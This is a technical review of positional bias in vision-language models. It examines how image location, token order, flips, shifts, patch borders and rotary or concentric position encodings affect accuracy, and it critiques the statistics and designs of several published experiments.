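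The paper also tries to isolate the language model by replacing the image with a grid of text. The grids ranged from 8 by 8 to 64 by 64 entries, with one target word, such as "zebra", among asterisks or random words. This removes the encoder and projector but keeps the causal mask, the position numbers and the row-by-row order. Llama 3 8B found the target word in 99.96 per cent of grids with one kind of filler and 84.64 per cent with the other. The paper is inconsistent about which filler gave which result, but the asterisks were probably easier. When asked for the word's coordinates, the model was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

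An accuracy map would make the text-grid control informative. Higher accuracy around the edges would suggest that the bias comes from the decoder, while uniform accuracy would suggest the encoder or projector. Fan and colleagues state that the language models show position bias on these grids, but they report only overall accuracies, so the text results cannot be compared with those for the middle and surrounding regions of the images.

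Replacing pictures with words makes the content easier to read as well as bypassing the encoder, so better scores on a text grid don't show that the encoder was at fault. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, drew the same fifteen-by-fifteen patterns as either text symbols or filled squares, and gave both to the models as images. Claude Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 transcribed about 91 per cent of cells correctly from the symbols, while all three models tested, including Gemini 3, managed only 60 to 73 per cent from the squares. Readable symbols therefore help a great deal even when the encoder stays in place.

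### When every right answer is "yes"

In the nine-picture test, a matching picture is always present, so the accuracy map shows how often the model answers yes. When Zhu and colleagues altered LLaVA-NeXT's position numbers, its average yes-rate rose from 65 to 96 per cent. The model may have become much better at matching captions to pictures, or it may have become more inclined to answer yes.

Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by adding trials on which the right answer is "no". Let H be the share of "yes" answers when the target is present and F the share when it is absent. With z as the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution,

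sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A larger d′ means the model better distinguishes present targets from absent ones. A negative c means it is biased towards answering "yes", and a positive c means it is biased towards answering "no".

For a separate d′ and c in every cell, the absent trials need a location as well. If no picture in the grid resembles the caption, a wrong "yes" belongs to the whole image and to no cell in particular. The experimenter can solve this by putting a near miss in the cell, such as a blue car when the caption describes a red one. Suppose a model gave the following (invented) results:

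| Cell | "Yes" to a match (H) | "Yes" to a near miss (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top middle | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Bottom left | 65% | 24% | 1.09 | +0.16 |
| Centre | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |

The published test would give only the H column. The top middle would look 15 points better than the bottom left, although the model distinguishes matches from near misses equally well in both. The top middle and the centre would look the same, although sensitivity is almost twice as high at the centre.

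A general bias toward answering "yes" can't explain the differences between the LLaVA cells, because Zhu and colleagues used the same captions and distractors in all nine. It is unclear whether a "yes" bias that depends on location contributes to them. A decoder that gives extra weight to the top row would be more likely to answer "yes" to a match there, but also to a near match.

Models can habitually favour certain locations in their answers. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), models had to choose a cell in a three-by-three grid with one black cell at the top left. With a Chinese prompt, GPT-5.1 picked the middle cell 47 times out of 50. Claude picked the middle right cell 49 times out of 50 in English, but in Chinese it picked the top left 35 times. The architecture and the image were the same in both languages, so neither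 explains the switch. In a canvas test where the model must say where an object is, such a habit would raise accuracy in the favoured cell whether or not the model had found the object.

*CIVET* avoids the bias towards "yes" or "no" by offering several answers, but models can favour one of those too. LLaVA-NeXT 7B answered "glossy" for almost every surface and scored 50 per cent. An accuracy map of those answers would be flat because the model was not using the image.

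### Sampling error and ceilings

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent trials is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

*CIVET* has 72 objects per cell for the shape question, and the nine-picture test has 10,000 pictures per cell.

| True accuracy | Standard error with 72 trials | Standard error with 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 points | 0.50 points |
| 65% | 5.6 points | 0.48 points |
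| 83% | 4.4 points | 0.38 points |
| 97% | 2.0 points | 0.17 points |

LLaVA-NeXT 13B's accuracies of 83 and 90 per cent in the top corners correspond to 12 and 7 errors. If every cell had a true accuracy of 97 per cent, a given cell would have seven or more errors about 0.6 per cent of the time, and more than a third of 81-cell maps would contain such a cell by chance. The 90 per cent corner is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. A cell with twelve errors would occur by chance in only about one in 8,000 maps, so the 83 per cent corner is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 7B model's similar result is further evidence of this.

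This calculation treats the errors as independent, which they may not be. Each colour accounts for 12 of the 72 objects, so errors on one colour in one corner could produce the whole effect. The surface question probably uses only 48 objects per cell, because a third of the objects are neither matte nor glossy, and this would give a standard error of 7 points near chance. The fall from 81 to 45 per cent is still much too large to be noise.

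At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-VL 32B's nine accuracies have a variance of 0.28 squared percentage points. Independent sampling alone would produce about 0.15, so the shape of that map is weak evidence of a positional pattern. The 7B model's variance is 1.74, about twelve times what sampling would produce.

The formula for independent samples overstates the standard error of a difference between cells, because every cell uses the same pictures and a difficult caption lowers accuracy in all of them. The standard error depends instead on how many answers change when the picture moves. If 1,000 of the 10,000 answers change between two cells, about half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is √1,000 / 10,000, or 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for independent samples. Publishing the number of changed answers would make small differences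 easier to judge.

High accuracy also hides bias by shrinking the difference in accuracy between cells. If two cells differ by 0.6 in log-odds and the weaker one is at 50 per cent, the stronger one is at 65 per cent, and an experimenter needs about 90 trials per cell to detect the difference at two standard errors. If the weaker one is at 97 per cent, the stronger one is at 98.3 per cent, and the experimenter needs about 1,000 trials per cell. Even a perfect score on 72 objects is compatible with a true accuracy of 96 per cent. Molmo's flat shape map may therefore conceal a bias as large in log-odds as one that would be plain in a weaker model. At the image size used for the maps, halving the width and height of the objects did not move Molmo's score off the ceiling.

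The problem grows as models improve. Qwen3-VL-8B, from 2025, answered every question correctly on the simple synthetic scenes in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, but only 88 per cent on photographs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of newer models in *Grid2Matrix* by filling the canvas with coloured squares and asking for the whole grid as numbers. GPT-5-mini transcribed three-by-three grids perfectly but got only 41.5 per cent of the cells right at twelve by twelve. Gemini 3 Flash still got 87.8 per cent right at twenty by twenty.

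Accuracy varied considerably with position. GPT-5-mini's correct cells clustered at the top left. Gemini 3 Flash had trouble with the top and bottom rows of the 20-by-20 grid. In the 8B versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, accuracy declined to the right and down the grid, then partly recovered in the last rows. But the models also write out the cells from left to right and top to bottom, so a model that loses its place while writing would produce the same decline. A classifier applied to the two open models' encoders recovered every cell of a 32-by-32 grid, which suggests that the errors arise after the encoder. Asking about one cell at a time, or asking for the rows from the bottom up, would separate the effect of an object's position in the image from that of its position in the answer.

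### Patch borders and blank backgrounds

Moving an object by a few pixels can change how the patch borders divide it. In the 2024 digit test, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by sliding a number across the canvas. Most models were less accurate when the number lay wholly inside one column of patches than when a vertical border cut through it. The difference was around 10 points even in Qwen-VL-Chat, which was otherwise close to perfect. They suggest this is because an object spread over more patches gets more tokens. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for coloured squares, which their classifier recovered more accurately when they lay inside a patch than when a border split them. No single correction will therefore work for every kind of object.

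Patch borders can distort an accuracy map, depending on the size of its cells. *CIVET* divides the image into nine cells across. At 672 pixels, each cell is 74.7 pixels wide, or five and a third patches in LLaVA-NeXT, so an object lines up with the patch borders in the same way only in every third cell. This could make accuracy vary in a repeating pattern across the map, but not rise steadily from top to bottom. In the nine-picture test, each picture covers exactly 16 by 16 patches at the same image size, so the borders fall identically in all nine cells. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* makes its objects one, three or five patches wide, so the same alignment would be easy to arrange there.

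Few training images can have looked like a lone cyan star on black, so the star map can't reflect how often photographers placed cyan stars in each part of the frame. A model may still have learned more generally that subjects sit in the middle. A blank canvas also lacks the context of a photograph. InternVL described one of Fan and colleagues' canvases as a pure white background with no recognisable object, so a low score on a canvas may exaggerate how often a model would miss the same object in an ordinary scene.

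Cut-outs from photographs bring the test closer to the training data. *CIVET* includes a giraffe, an elephant and a zebra, and Molmo, which made no errors on shapes, named only 70 per cent of these correctly. That is far enough below 100 per cent that positional bias can show. However, with one cut-out of each animal, each cell contains only three images, and its standard error of 26 points is too large for a reliable accuracy map.

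A larger set could test framing statistics directly by comparing the top-to-bottom gap for aeroplanes with the gap for sofas. At 80 per cent accuracy, detecting a 5-point difference between the two gaps would take about 1,000 images of each object in each half of the canvas, if the errors are independent. About 28 cut-outs of each object would be enough if each were placed in all 36 cells above the middle row of *CIVET*'s grid and all 36 below it.

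## Flipped, rotated and shifted images

A photograph and its mirror image show the same objects at the same sizes against the same background. If a model recognises a dog on the left of the photograph but misses it in the mirror image, the dog's breed and the lighting can't explain the difference. Pairing an image with an altered copy therefore controls for content and difficulty, and unlike placing objects on a plain canvas, it keeps the context of a real scene. The comparison is fair only if the object looks equally natural in both copies.

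Some alterations move an object much farther through the decoder's sequence than others do. The table shows this for a patch in row 2, column 4 of LLaVA-1.5's 24-by-24 grid, counting from zero.

| Alteration | New place | New index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | row 2, column 4 | 52 | 0 |
| Shift right by one patch | row 2, column 5 | 53 | +1 |
| Mirror flip | row 2, column 19 | 67 | +15 |
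| Upside-down flip | row 21, column 4 | 508 | +456 |
| Half-turn | row 21, column 19 | 523 | +471 |

### Mirror flips

Mirroring is harmless for a dog or a cup, but it reverses writing and turns a left hand into a right one. Cui and colleagues note that text and hands can reveal that an image has been mirrored. If a model reads a shop sign less well after a flip, the backward letters are a more likely cause than the sign's new position.

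*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses mirrored photographs as controls for questions whose answer is "left" or "right". The models tested, including Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5, were about as accurate on the mirrored copies as on the originals, and the paper concludes that flipping adds no difficulty. Similar averages can't rule out positional bias, though. If about half the objects start on each side, a model that is more accurate on one side will gain accuracy on the objects that move there and lose about as much on those that move away.

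Cui and colleagues asked 383 questions about whether one object was to the left or right of another, then asked them again about mirrored copies of the images, which reverses the correct answer. Scoring each original and its mirrored copy as a pair is more informative than scoring them separately.

| Model | Right on the original | Right on both copies | Same answer to both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
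| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73.1% | 48.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.1% | 85.4% | 8.6% |
| InternVL3 2B | 72.1% | 63.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93.2% | 89.8% | 6.3% |

A model that gives the same answer to both copies must be wrong about one of them. Qwen2.5-VL 3B did this almost half the time, mostly by answering "left" twice. It answered "left" to 71 per cent of the original questions, although this was correct for only 48 per cent. "Left" was always the first option, so the model may favour the first option rather than the word "left".

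Mirror flips have one advantage over other ways of moving an object, which is that they leave the frequency term of the additive model unchanged if the training photographs show dogs equally often on the left and on the right. Any remaining difference then comes from the encoder or the token order. Checking this condition requires counting the dogs on each side, and the captions might still describe the two sides differently.

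### Swapping two pictures

Suppose an experimenter joins pictures A and B side by side, asks a model to describe the result, then swaps them and asks again. There are four possible outcomes:

| Described first with A on the left | Described first with B on the left | What the choice follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The object: A comes first wherever it is |
| B | B | The object: B comes first wherever it is |
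| A | B | The frame: the left side comes first both times |
| B | A | The frame: the right side comes first both times |

A model that always starts with the left picture might do so because of raster order, which puts that picture's tokens earlier in every row. It might equally have learned to do so from photographs with the main subject on the left, or from captions that start with what is on the left. Swapping the pictures can't distinguish these explanations because, like flips, half-turns and shifts, it moves only pixels.

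A model that guesses at random will pick the same position in both orders for half of all pairs, so only rates well above 50 per cent are evidence of a preference for one position. In *TASTE* (2026), six models judged pairs of graphic designs with the images in both orders. Kimi-VL picked the same position in both orders for 87 per cent of pairs, about the rate expected if it ignored the designs and picked one position 93 per cent of the time. The figures for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-VL 32B were 44 and 46 per cent. *TASTE* attributes these same-position verdicts to position too, but random guessing would produce slightly more of them, and both models were only about 53 per cent accurate overall.

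### The left picture first in 97 per cent of cases

In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues used 50 pairs of pictures from Caltech-101, a 2004 collection of photographs sorted by object category. They resized each picture to 512 by 512 pixels and joined each pair side by side in both orders, which made 100 images. They asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B and AIN, a model tuned for Arabic, to "Describe the image", and checked which picture each answer described first. Both models started with the left picture in 97 per cent of cases.

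Three exceptions can affect at most three pairs, so the model started on the left both times in at least 47 of the 50 pairs. The preference clearly follows position in the frame, but the sampling settings may have exaggerated its strength. The models ran at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between any two candidate words. If a single word decided which picture came first, and the odds were the same for every image, 97 per cent at this setting would correspond to 85 per cent at a temperature of 1.

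Chaudhary and colleagues also told seven models to describe each image from left to right and then from right to left. They subtracted the length of the second answer from the length of the first and treated a difference of more than 60 characters as a bias. They repeated this with pairs of desktop screenshots, such as a Gmail inbox beside the YouTube homepage.

| Model | Caltech: longer left to right | Caltech: longer right to left | Caltech: mean difference (characters) | Screenshots: mean difference (characters) |
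|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 80% | 8% | +472.8 | +30.7 |
| InternVL3 8B | 77% | 5% | +393.5 | +114.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 39% | 14% | +81.1 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 48% | 33% | +54.3 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 16% | +43.0 | −33.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 39% | 31% | +14.0 | +45.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14% | 9% | +3.3 | −179.7 |

On the Caltech pictures, the two InternVL models wrote far more when going from left to right, while the closed models were closer to balance. Claude's split of 39 to 31 could be due to chance. Asking for the answer in a fixed format, with one entry per picture, reduced InternVL2's mean difference from 473 characters to 34.

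On the screenshots, GPT-5 Nano wrote more text from right to left than from left to right in 67 per cent of cases. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that it may pay more attention to the right side of dense images. But they made the 45 pairs from only ten screenshots and seem to have shown each pair in only one arrangement, so the result could depend on which screenshots were on the right. With the fixed format, the mean difference changed from −180 characters to +11.

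The length of the whole answer also doesn't show how much a model wrote about each picture. A model that writes more when going in the usual left-to-right direction would seem biased towards the left even if it gave both pictures equal space. A model can also have a strong preference when its answers are about the same length in both directions. Qwen2.5-VL's mean difference in length on the screenshots was only 8 characters, yet it usually began with the left picture when told to go from right to left.

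### Does the habit come from the architecture?

Chaudhary and colleagues cited the Arabic result and also pointed out that the annotation guidelines they read did not ask for left-first descriptions. They concluded that the cause probably lay in the position encoding or the vision encoder.

AIN's fine-tuning left the effects of earlier training in place, and it included English as well as Arabic. Its developers used 3.6 million Arabic–English samples, according to the survey *Arabic Multimodal Machine Learning* (2025). Chaudhary and colleagues say that a model trained entirely on right-to-left languages would give more conclusive evidence.

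Even that might not be enough, because computers store Arabic text in reading order, so the first word of a sentence is the first token, just as in English. A decoder could learn to start on the right from descriptions that start there, or perhaps from images of Arabic writing, but not from Arabic text alone. Captions translated from English, which the survey mentions as training data for another Arabic model, would tend to keep the English writer's order.

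The language of the prompt seems to matter little in a related task. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) prompted five models in 14 languages to match two images to captions, and measured whether they preferred one order of the images. On a scale where zero means no preference, the average preference had a size of 0.02 in Arabic and 0.05 in English.

The guidelines came from PixMo and Visual Genome, two large collections of images with descriptions. PixMo annotators were asked to describe salient objects first, and Visual Genome's guidelines emphasise prominent elements. Chaudhary and colleagues did not analyse the annotations themselves, and they concede that people may start on the left without being told to. Counting how often the left object comes first in captions that mention an object on each side would test this directly.

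The size of the preference is also hard to explain as a gradual effect of token distance. Each visual token in Qwen2.5-VL covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the joined image is about 37 tokens wide and 18 high. The rows of the two pictures alternate in the sequence, so their average indices differ by only about 18. A preference of 97 per cent is 3.5 in log-odds, or 0.19 for each position of that difference. If the pictures were stacked, their average indices would differ by about 330, and the same rate would give an implausibly large preference of more than 60 in log-odds.

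Raster order could still be the cause if the decoder starts with whatever comes first, because it could do so with a gap of any size. Reversing the tokens within each row after the encoder would test this explanation.

RoPE in the decoder is unlikely to cause Qwen2.5-VL's positional bias, although Chaudhary and colleagues suggest it might. Cui and colleagues calculated that mirroring the width position numbers of an image 36 tokens wide changes each rotation by at most 0.0062 radians, about a third of a degree.

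Newer models do not all favour the same part of the image. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), models and people chose between conflicting cues in different parts of an image. Gemma-4-12B chose the left cue 72.2 per cent of the time and the top one 69.1 per cent, compared with 51.2 and 50.5 per cent for people. InternVL3.5-8B preferred the bottom, at 65.2 per cent. As with the conflicting LLaVA maps, raster order alone would not explain the difference between these models. Gemma's horizontal preference is also slightly larger than its vertical one, whereas a pure distance effect would make the horizontal preference many times smaller.

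None of this shows that models recognise objects on the left more accurately, because a model could always start its description on the left and still describe both pictures equally well. Chaudhary and colleagues' images could be used to test accuracy by scoring whether the model names each object correctly.

### Upside-down images

Rotating an image by 180 degrees moves a corner object far along the sequence, but it also turns the object upside down, which is rare in training photographs. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models 300 photographs at four rotations and asked them to choose the angle. Guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was correct on 99 per cent of the upright images and 5 per cent of the upside-down ones, while GPT-4o was correct on 93 per cent of the upside-down ones. On a smaller set of 50 photographs, people averaged over 97 per cent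 at every angle.

Niu and colleagues suggest that the models default to "upright" because they saw mostly upright images in training. If so, Qwen's 99 per cent score on upright images is weak evidence that it can recognise them, since a model that always answered "upright" would score 100 per cent.

Turning an image upside down can also make the right answer unclear, because a cup on a table is arguably still on the table in the flipped image. Cui and colleagues flipped photographs this way and asked models whether one object was on or under another. Between 28 and 50 per cent of answers stayed the same, compared with 0 to 4 per cent of left–right answers after a mirror flip. The researchers suggest that some models may have answered according to gravity or to which object supported the other.

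Photographs with objects in different places can help separate the effect of inversion from the effect of location. In an invented example, suppose rotating the images by 180 degrees lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points for objects that start at the top and by 20 points for objects that start at the bottom. If inversion lowers accuracy equally for both groups and the two effects add, inversion accounts for a 30-point drop, and being at the bottom instead of the top accounts for a 10-point drop. The two groups would need to contain similar objects, because inverting an aeroplane may lower accuracy less than inverting a sofa.

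### Small shifts and tilts

A shift to the right by d pixels can be written as

d = p × k + r

where p is the width of a patch, k is a whole number of patches and r is the remainder. The whole patches raise the object's index by k. The remainder changes how the patch borders divide the object, even when k is zero and the index hardly changes.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted photographs left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, moving the strip pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. They also rotated the photographs by 30 degrees in each direction. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied the same shifts and rotations to newer models. The table gives the share of altered copies that changed the model's answer, and the share of images for which at least one altered copy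 changed it.

| Model | Shifted copies | Images, any shift | Tilted copies | Images, either tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 4% | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 6% | 17% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 36% | 26% | 34% |

(The last two rows come from Wani and colleagues, who used a different set of questions.)

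These changes are too frequent to be a gradual effect of location. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks its input to 336 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift of a photograph 1,024 pixels wide becomes about 5 pixels, less than half a patch. Even a shift of one whole patch raises the index by only 1, which would change the log-odds by about 0.002 in the earlier example, where accuracy differed by 10 points between the top and bottom halves.

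The changed answers also cluster in certain images. If each of the eight shifts independently changed 6 per cent of answers, 39 per cent of images would be affected at least once, but for Qwen2.5-VL only 17 per cent were. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this model was right 88 per cent of the time on questions where its answer stayed the same under every visual change they tried, compared with 79 per cent overall. Small shifts may therefore mostly change answers to questions the model was unsure about.

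Wani and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Across 27,944 shifted copies, Qwen3-VL 2B's answers changed from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times, a net loss of 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. With Gemma 3 4B, slightly more answers became right than became wrong. In their separate check of Qwen3-VL 2B on 100 images, blurring changed 8.0 per cent of answers and JPEG compression changed 7.4 per cent, although neither moves anything in the image.

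Tilting lowered Qwen3-VL 2B's accuracy more, by a net 1.8 percentage points. Rosenfeld and colleagues enlarged the canvas so that no corners were lost. For a square photograph, the new canvas is 1.37 times as wide, so a model with a fixed input size receives each object at 73 per cent of its original width. An object at the middle of one edge moves by about six patches in LLaVA-1.5's grid, and one at the centre doesn't move. A loss of accuracy could therefore come from the tilt, the smaller size or the new location.

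Patch borders are easier to deal with. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a method that shifts the patch grid by several amounts smaller than a patch, realigns the predictions and averages them. An experimenter could average over r in this way at each location, then vary k to measure the effect of location. They could avoid wrapping the edges by cutting the shifted images as 336-pixel windows from a wider photograph. Sliding the window 14 pixels at a time would move the object one patch per step across most of the frame and keep the same pixels in its patches, although the background at the edges would change.

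## Models trained with the visual tokens in reverse order

In a pilot experiment, Xing and colleagues trained two models on the same images with the visual tokens in opposite orders. Reversing the order changes which indices in the decoder's sequence correspond to each image location, whereas flipping images, shifting them or pasting in objects does not. This is the most direct test of token order with the training data held fixed. The order affected where in the image the models were accurate, but much of the accuracy map was the same for both.

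### Two models and 144 places

Both models followed the LLaVA design and were trained on the same data with the same settings. One received the visual tokens in raster order, and the other received them in reverse, from the bottom right to the top left. The question came after the image in both models, so reversing the order put the top-left token next to the question and the bottom-right token 576 positions away.

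Training ran for 20,000 steps with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. The LLaVA recipe doesn't train the vision encoder either. The two decoders therefore started from the same text-trained weights and received the same encoder output for each patch.

Xing's team cropped 3,000 objects from COCO photographs along their bounding boxes. They pasted each one at 144 positions, in a 12-by-12 grid, on a canvas filled with the average colour of ImageNet images. For each position, they asked the model whether the object was in the image, for a total of 432,000 questions per model. The published maps show how many of the 3,000 answers at each position were correct.

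The raster model did better when the object was low in the image, and the reversed model did better when it was high. A bias from the encoder or the photographs, or one that the decoders learned during image training, would have favoured the same region in both models. The bias therefore most likely came from the decoders' design or from their earlier training on text.

### Splitting the maps in two

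Let A be the raster model's count at some place and B the reversed model's count. Then

shared part = (A + B) / 2

order part = (A − B) / 2

The shared part estimates the positional bias tied to location in the image, and the order part estimates the bias that follows token order. A positive order part means the raster model did better at that location.

| Place | Raster (A) | Reversed (B) | Shared part | Order part |
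|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | 1013 | 1226 | 1119.5 | −106.5 |
| Bottom-left corner | 1196 | 1135 | 1165.5 | +30.5 |
| Row 11, column 9 | 1548 | 1410 | 1479 | +69 |

If all the answers were independent, each order part would have a standard error of about 19. The top-left value is more than five standard errors from zero, but the bottom-left value could be due to chance.

The models also seem to differ in how many answers they get right overall. If each place covers a two-by-two block of patches, reversal moves the top-left corner about 550 positions later and the bottom-left corner about 506 positions earlier. If distance had a steady effect, the order parts for the two corners should be similar in size and opposite in sign, but they are −106.5 and +30.5. The mismatch would make sense if the reversed model gave about 70 more correct answers than the raster model at every place,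 regardless of token order.

Comparing two places within each model removes a constant difference of that kind:

| Comparison | Change in the raster model | Part that stays with the image | Part that follows the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left to bottom left | +183 | +46 | +137 |
| Bottom left to row 11, column 9 | +352 | +313.5 | +38.5 |
| Top left to row 11, column 9 | +535 | +359.5 | +175.5 |

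Down the left edge, three quarters of the raster model's improvement follows the order. Between the bottom-left corner and row 11, column 9, almost nine tenths of it stays with the image. (The additive model works in log-odds and not in counts, but doing the sums in log-odds changes these shares by less than one percentage point.)

Distance alone can't explain the second of these comparisons. In raster order, row 11, column 9 is about 32 positions farther from the question than the bottom-left corner, yet the raster model gave 352 more correct answers for the farther position. Both models are weak along the bottom row, even though those tokens are closest to the question in raster order. The encoder may represent the edges of an image poorly, or the decoder may have learned from photographs that objects rarely appear there.

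Part of the order effect can also hide in the shared part. Under the additive model, reversal replaces order(s) with order(575 − s), so the two parts contain

shared part: ½ [order(s) + order(575 − s)]

order part: ½ [order(s) − order(575 − s)]

A decoder that used the middle of the sequence best would be weak in the top and bottom rows under either order, and the calculation would count this as an effect of the image. This probably doesn't explain the difference of 313.5, though, because the two places have similar indices in both models.

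### Why the result doesn't single out rotary encoding

Xing and colleagues concluded that rotary encoding weakens attention to distant tokens and so makes the model miss their content, but the design doesn't support a conclusion that specific. Reversing the sequence changes what each token can attend to as well as its distance from the question. The map would flip in the same way if early tokens do badly because they lack context, as Zhu and colleagues argue, or if the decoder had learned from text to rely on the most recent tokens.

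How strongly the experiment points to rotary encoding as the cause depends on what the experimenters reversed. The paper describes reversing the "sequential order of visual tokens", which would change the index, the position number and the mask together. Reversing only the position numbers would have left the mask unchanged and made the case for rotary encoding much stronger. The front page of the released code, *cca llava* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024), describes the remedy that came out of the pilot but not the reversed model, and the public collection of trained weights, *cca*, by xing0047, has only models with the remedy.

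Xing's team found that attention declined towards the upper left of the image with rotary encoding but not without it. This links rotary encoding to attention, but it doesn't show that weak attention leads to wrong answers.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) casts doubt on that step. In its experiment, LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. In layers 20 to 27, where the model attended to particular regions as it named an object, it paid similar amounts of attention to the image for real objects and made-up ones. The paper concludes that too little visual attention does not cause the model to make up objects. However, Xing's pilot counted cases in which the model denied that a visible object was there, and that error might have a different cause.

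The pilot also had only one training run for each order and no error bars. Training a second raster model with a different random seed would show how much two maps can differ by chance. The test questions were all about objects that were present, so the maps show the yes-rate, which ranged from 34 to 52 per cent at the three places in the table.

### A second reversed model

*MCA-LLaVA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication, but it is not independent because two of its authors also worked on the pilot. It compared several ways of numbering the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 7B, including reversed raster order, on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. In half of the questions, the object is absent.

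Accuracy was 79.8 per cent with raster order and 76.6 per cent with reversed order. Even with only 3,000 independent questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 1 percentage point, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap, but variation between training runs might.

Because half the answers should be "yes", it is possible to work backwards from accuracy and the F1 score, which combines how many present objects the model finds with how often its "yes" is right. Let a be the accuracy, H the share of "yes" answers for present objects and F the share for absent ones. Then

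H = F1 × (1 − a) / (1 − F1)

F = H + 1 − 2a

The F1 score was 79.3 per cent with raster order and 76.1 per cent with reversed order. The raster model answered "yes" for about 77 per cent of present objects and 18 per cent of absent ones, compared with about 75 and 21 per cent for the reversed model. (These rates are approximate because the published F1 is an average over three sets of questions.) The reversed model was therefore worse at telling present objects from absent ones, not just more reluctant to answer "yes".

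An order effect alone would not lower the average if objects were spread evenly over the photographs. Perhaps more of them lie in the lower half, where raster order puts them near the question, or perhaps a decoder trained on text adapts less well to an image given in reverse order. An accuracy map would help distinguish these possibilities, but Zhao's team compared only the two orders' overall scores. They also list the reversed model among different settings for position numbers, so here too it is unclear whether the mask changed with the order.

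Repeating the pilot with several encoders would be a useful next experiment. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026) describes suitable models, which are versions of LLaVA-1.5 retrained with four encoders, each with and without row-and-column rotary encoding, using the same decoder and training recipe. If the weak bottom row comes from the encoder, the shared part of the map should vary between encoders, while the order part should hardly change. In the versions with row-and-column encoding, an experimenter could reverse the sequence but keep each patch's row and column numbers, which would change the mask but not the rotary distances.

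Positional biases learned from text are harder to remove. Kutscher and colleagues avoided them by training image classifiers without a text-trained decoder. They ordered the patches by row, by column, diagonally, in a spiral, back and forth across rows, and along a Hilbert curve, which keeps consecutive patches adjacent in the image. None of these orders is a reversal, and a classifier's input doesn't end with a question, so patches can't be nearer to or farther from one.

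### Concentric ordering

Xing and colleagues used the pilot to motivate a remedy called concentric causal attention. It numbers the visual tokens in square rings, from the border of the image inwards. In LLaVA-1.5's 24-by-24 grid, counting rows and columns from zero,

position number = 1 + min(row, 23 − row, column, 23 − column)

All 92 patches on the border get the number 1, the next ring gets 2, and the four patches in the middle get 12. If the question starts at 13, no patch is more than 12 steps from the question's first word. The mask also changes so that a token can attend to its own ring and every ring outside it.

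| Patch | Raster: steps to the question | Raster: visual tokens it can attend to | Concentric: steps to the question | Concentric: visual tokens it can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 576 | 1 | 12 | 92 |
| Row 12, column 12 (centre) | 276 | 301 | 1 | 576 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 576 | 12 | 92 |

Under the concentric mask, the top-left patch is much closer to the question and can draw on more of the image, while the bottom-right patch is farther away and can draw on less. The centre becomes the region nearest the question and the only one that can attend to the whole image. The mask allows attention between 184,288 pairs of tokens, 11 per cent more than the 166,176 under the ordinary causal mask. However, rotary encoding no longer distinguishes patches within the same ring, so the decoder has to use the encoder's vectors to tell them apart.

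On the COCO photographs in POPE, accuracy rose from 81.38 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 to 86.86 per cent for the concentric model. The baseline figure came from another paper, which is a problem because reported scores for LLaVA-1.5 vary a lot. Zhao and colleagues list it at 79.8 per cent with greedy search, where the model always takes the most likely next token, and at 86.0 per cent with beam search, which tracks several candidate answers. Beam search should make little difference to a one-word answer, so the two figures may well come from different set-ups. Zhao's team put the concentric model at 86.5 per cent, which is 6.7 points above the greedy baseline and 0.5 points above the beam-search baseline.

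The improvement seems modest but fairly general across other benchmarks. In the same paper, the concentric model scored 63.5 on GQA, a set of questions about the contents of photographs, compared with 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5. On VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, it scored 53.7 compared with 50.0. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored slightly lower, with 64.0 compared with 64.3.

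### Shorter distances or a favoured centre?

Even if the whole gain on POPE is real, it has several possible causes. Concentric ordering simultaneously shortens the distances, changes the mask and puts the central tokens next to the question. This last change may matter most on COCO, where objects cluster near the middle of the photograph. A model that makes better use of central tokens would score higher there even if its attention to the edges had not improved.

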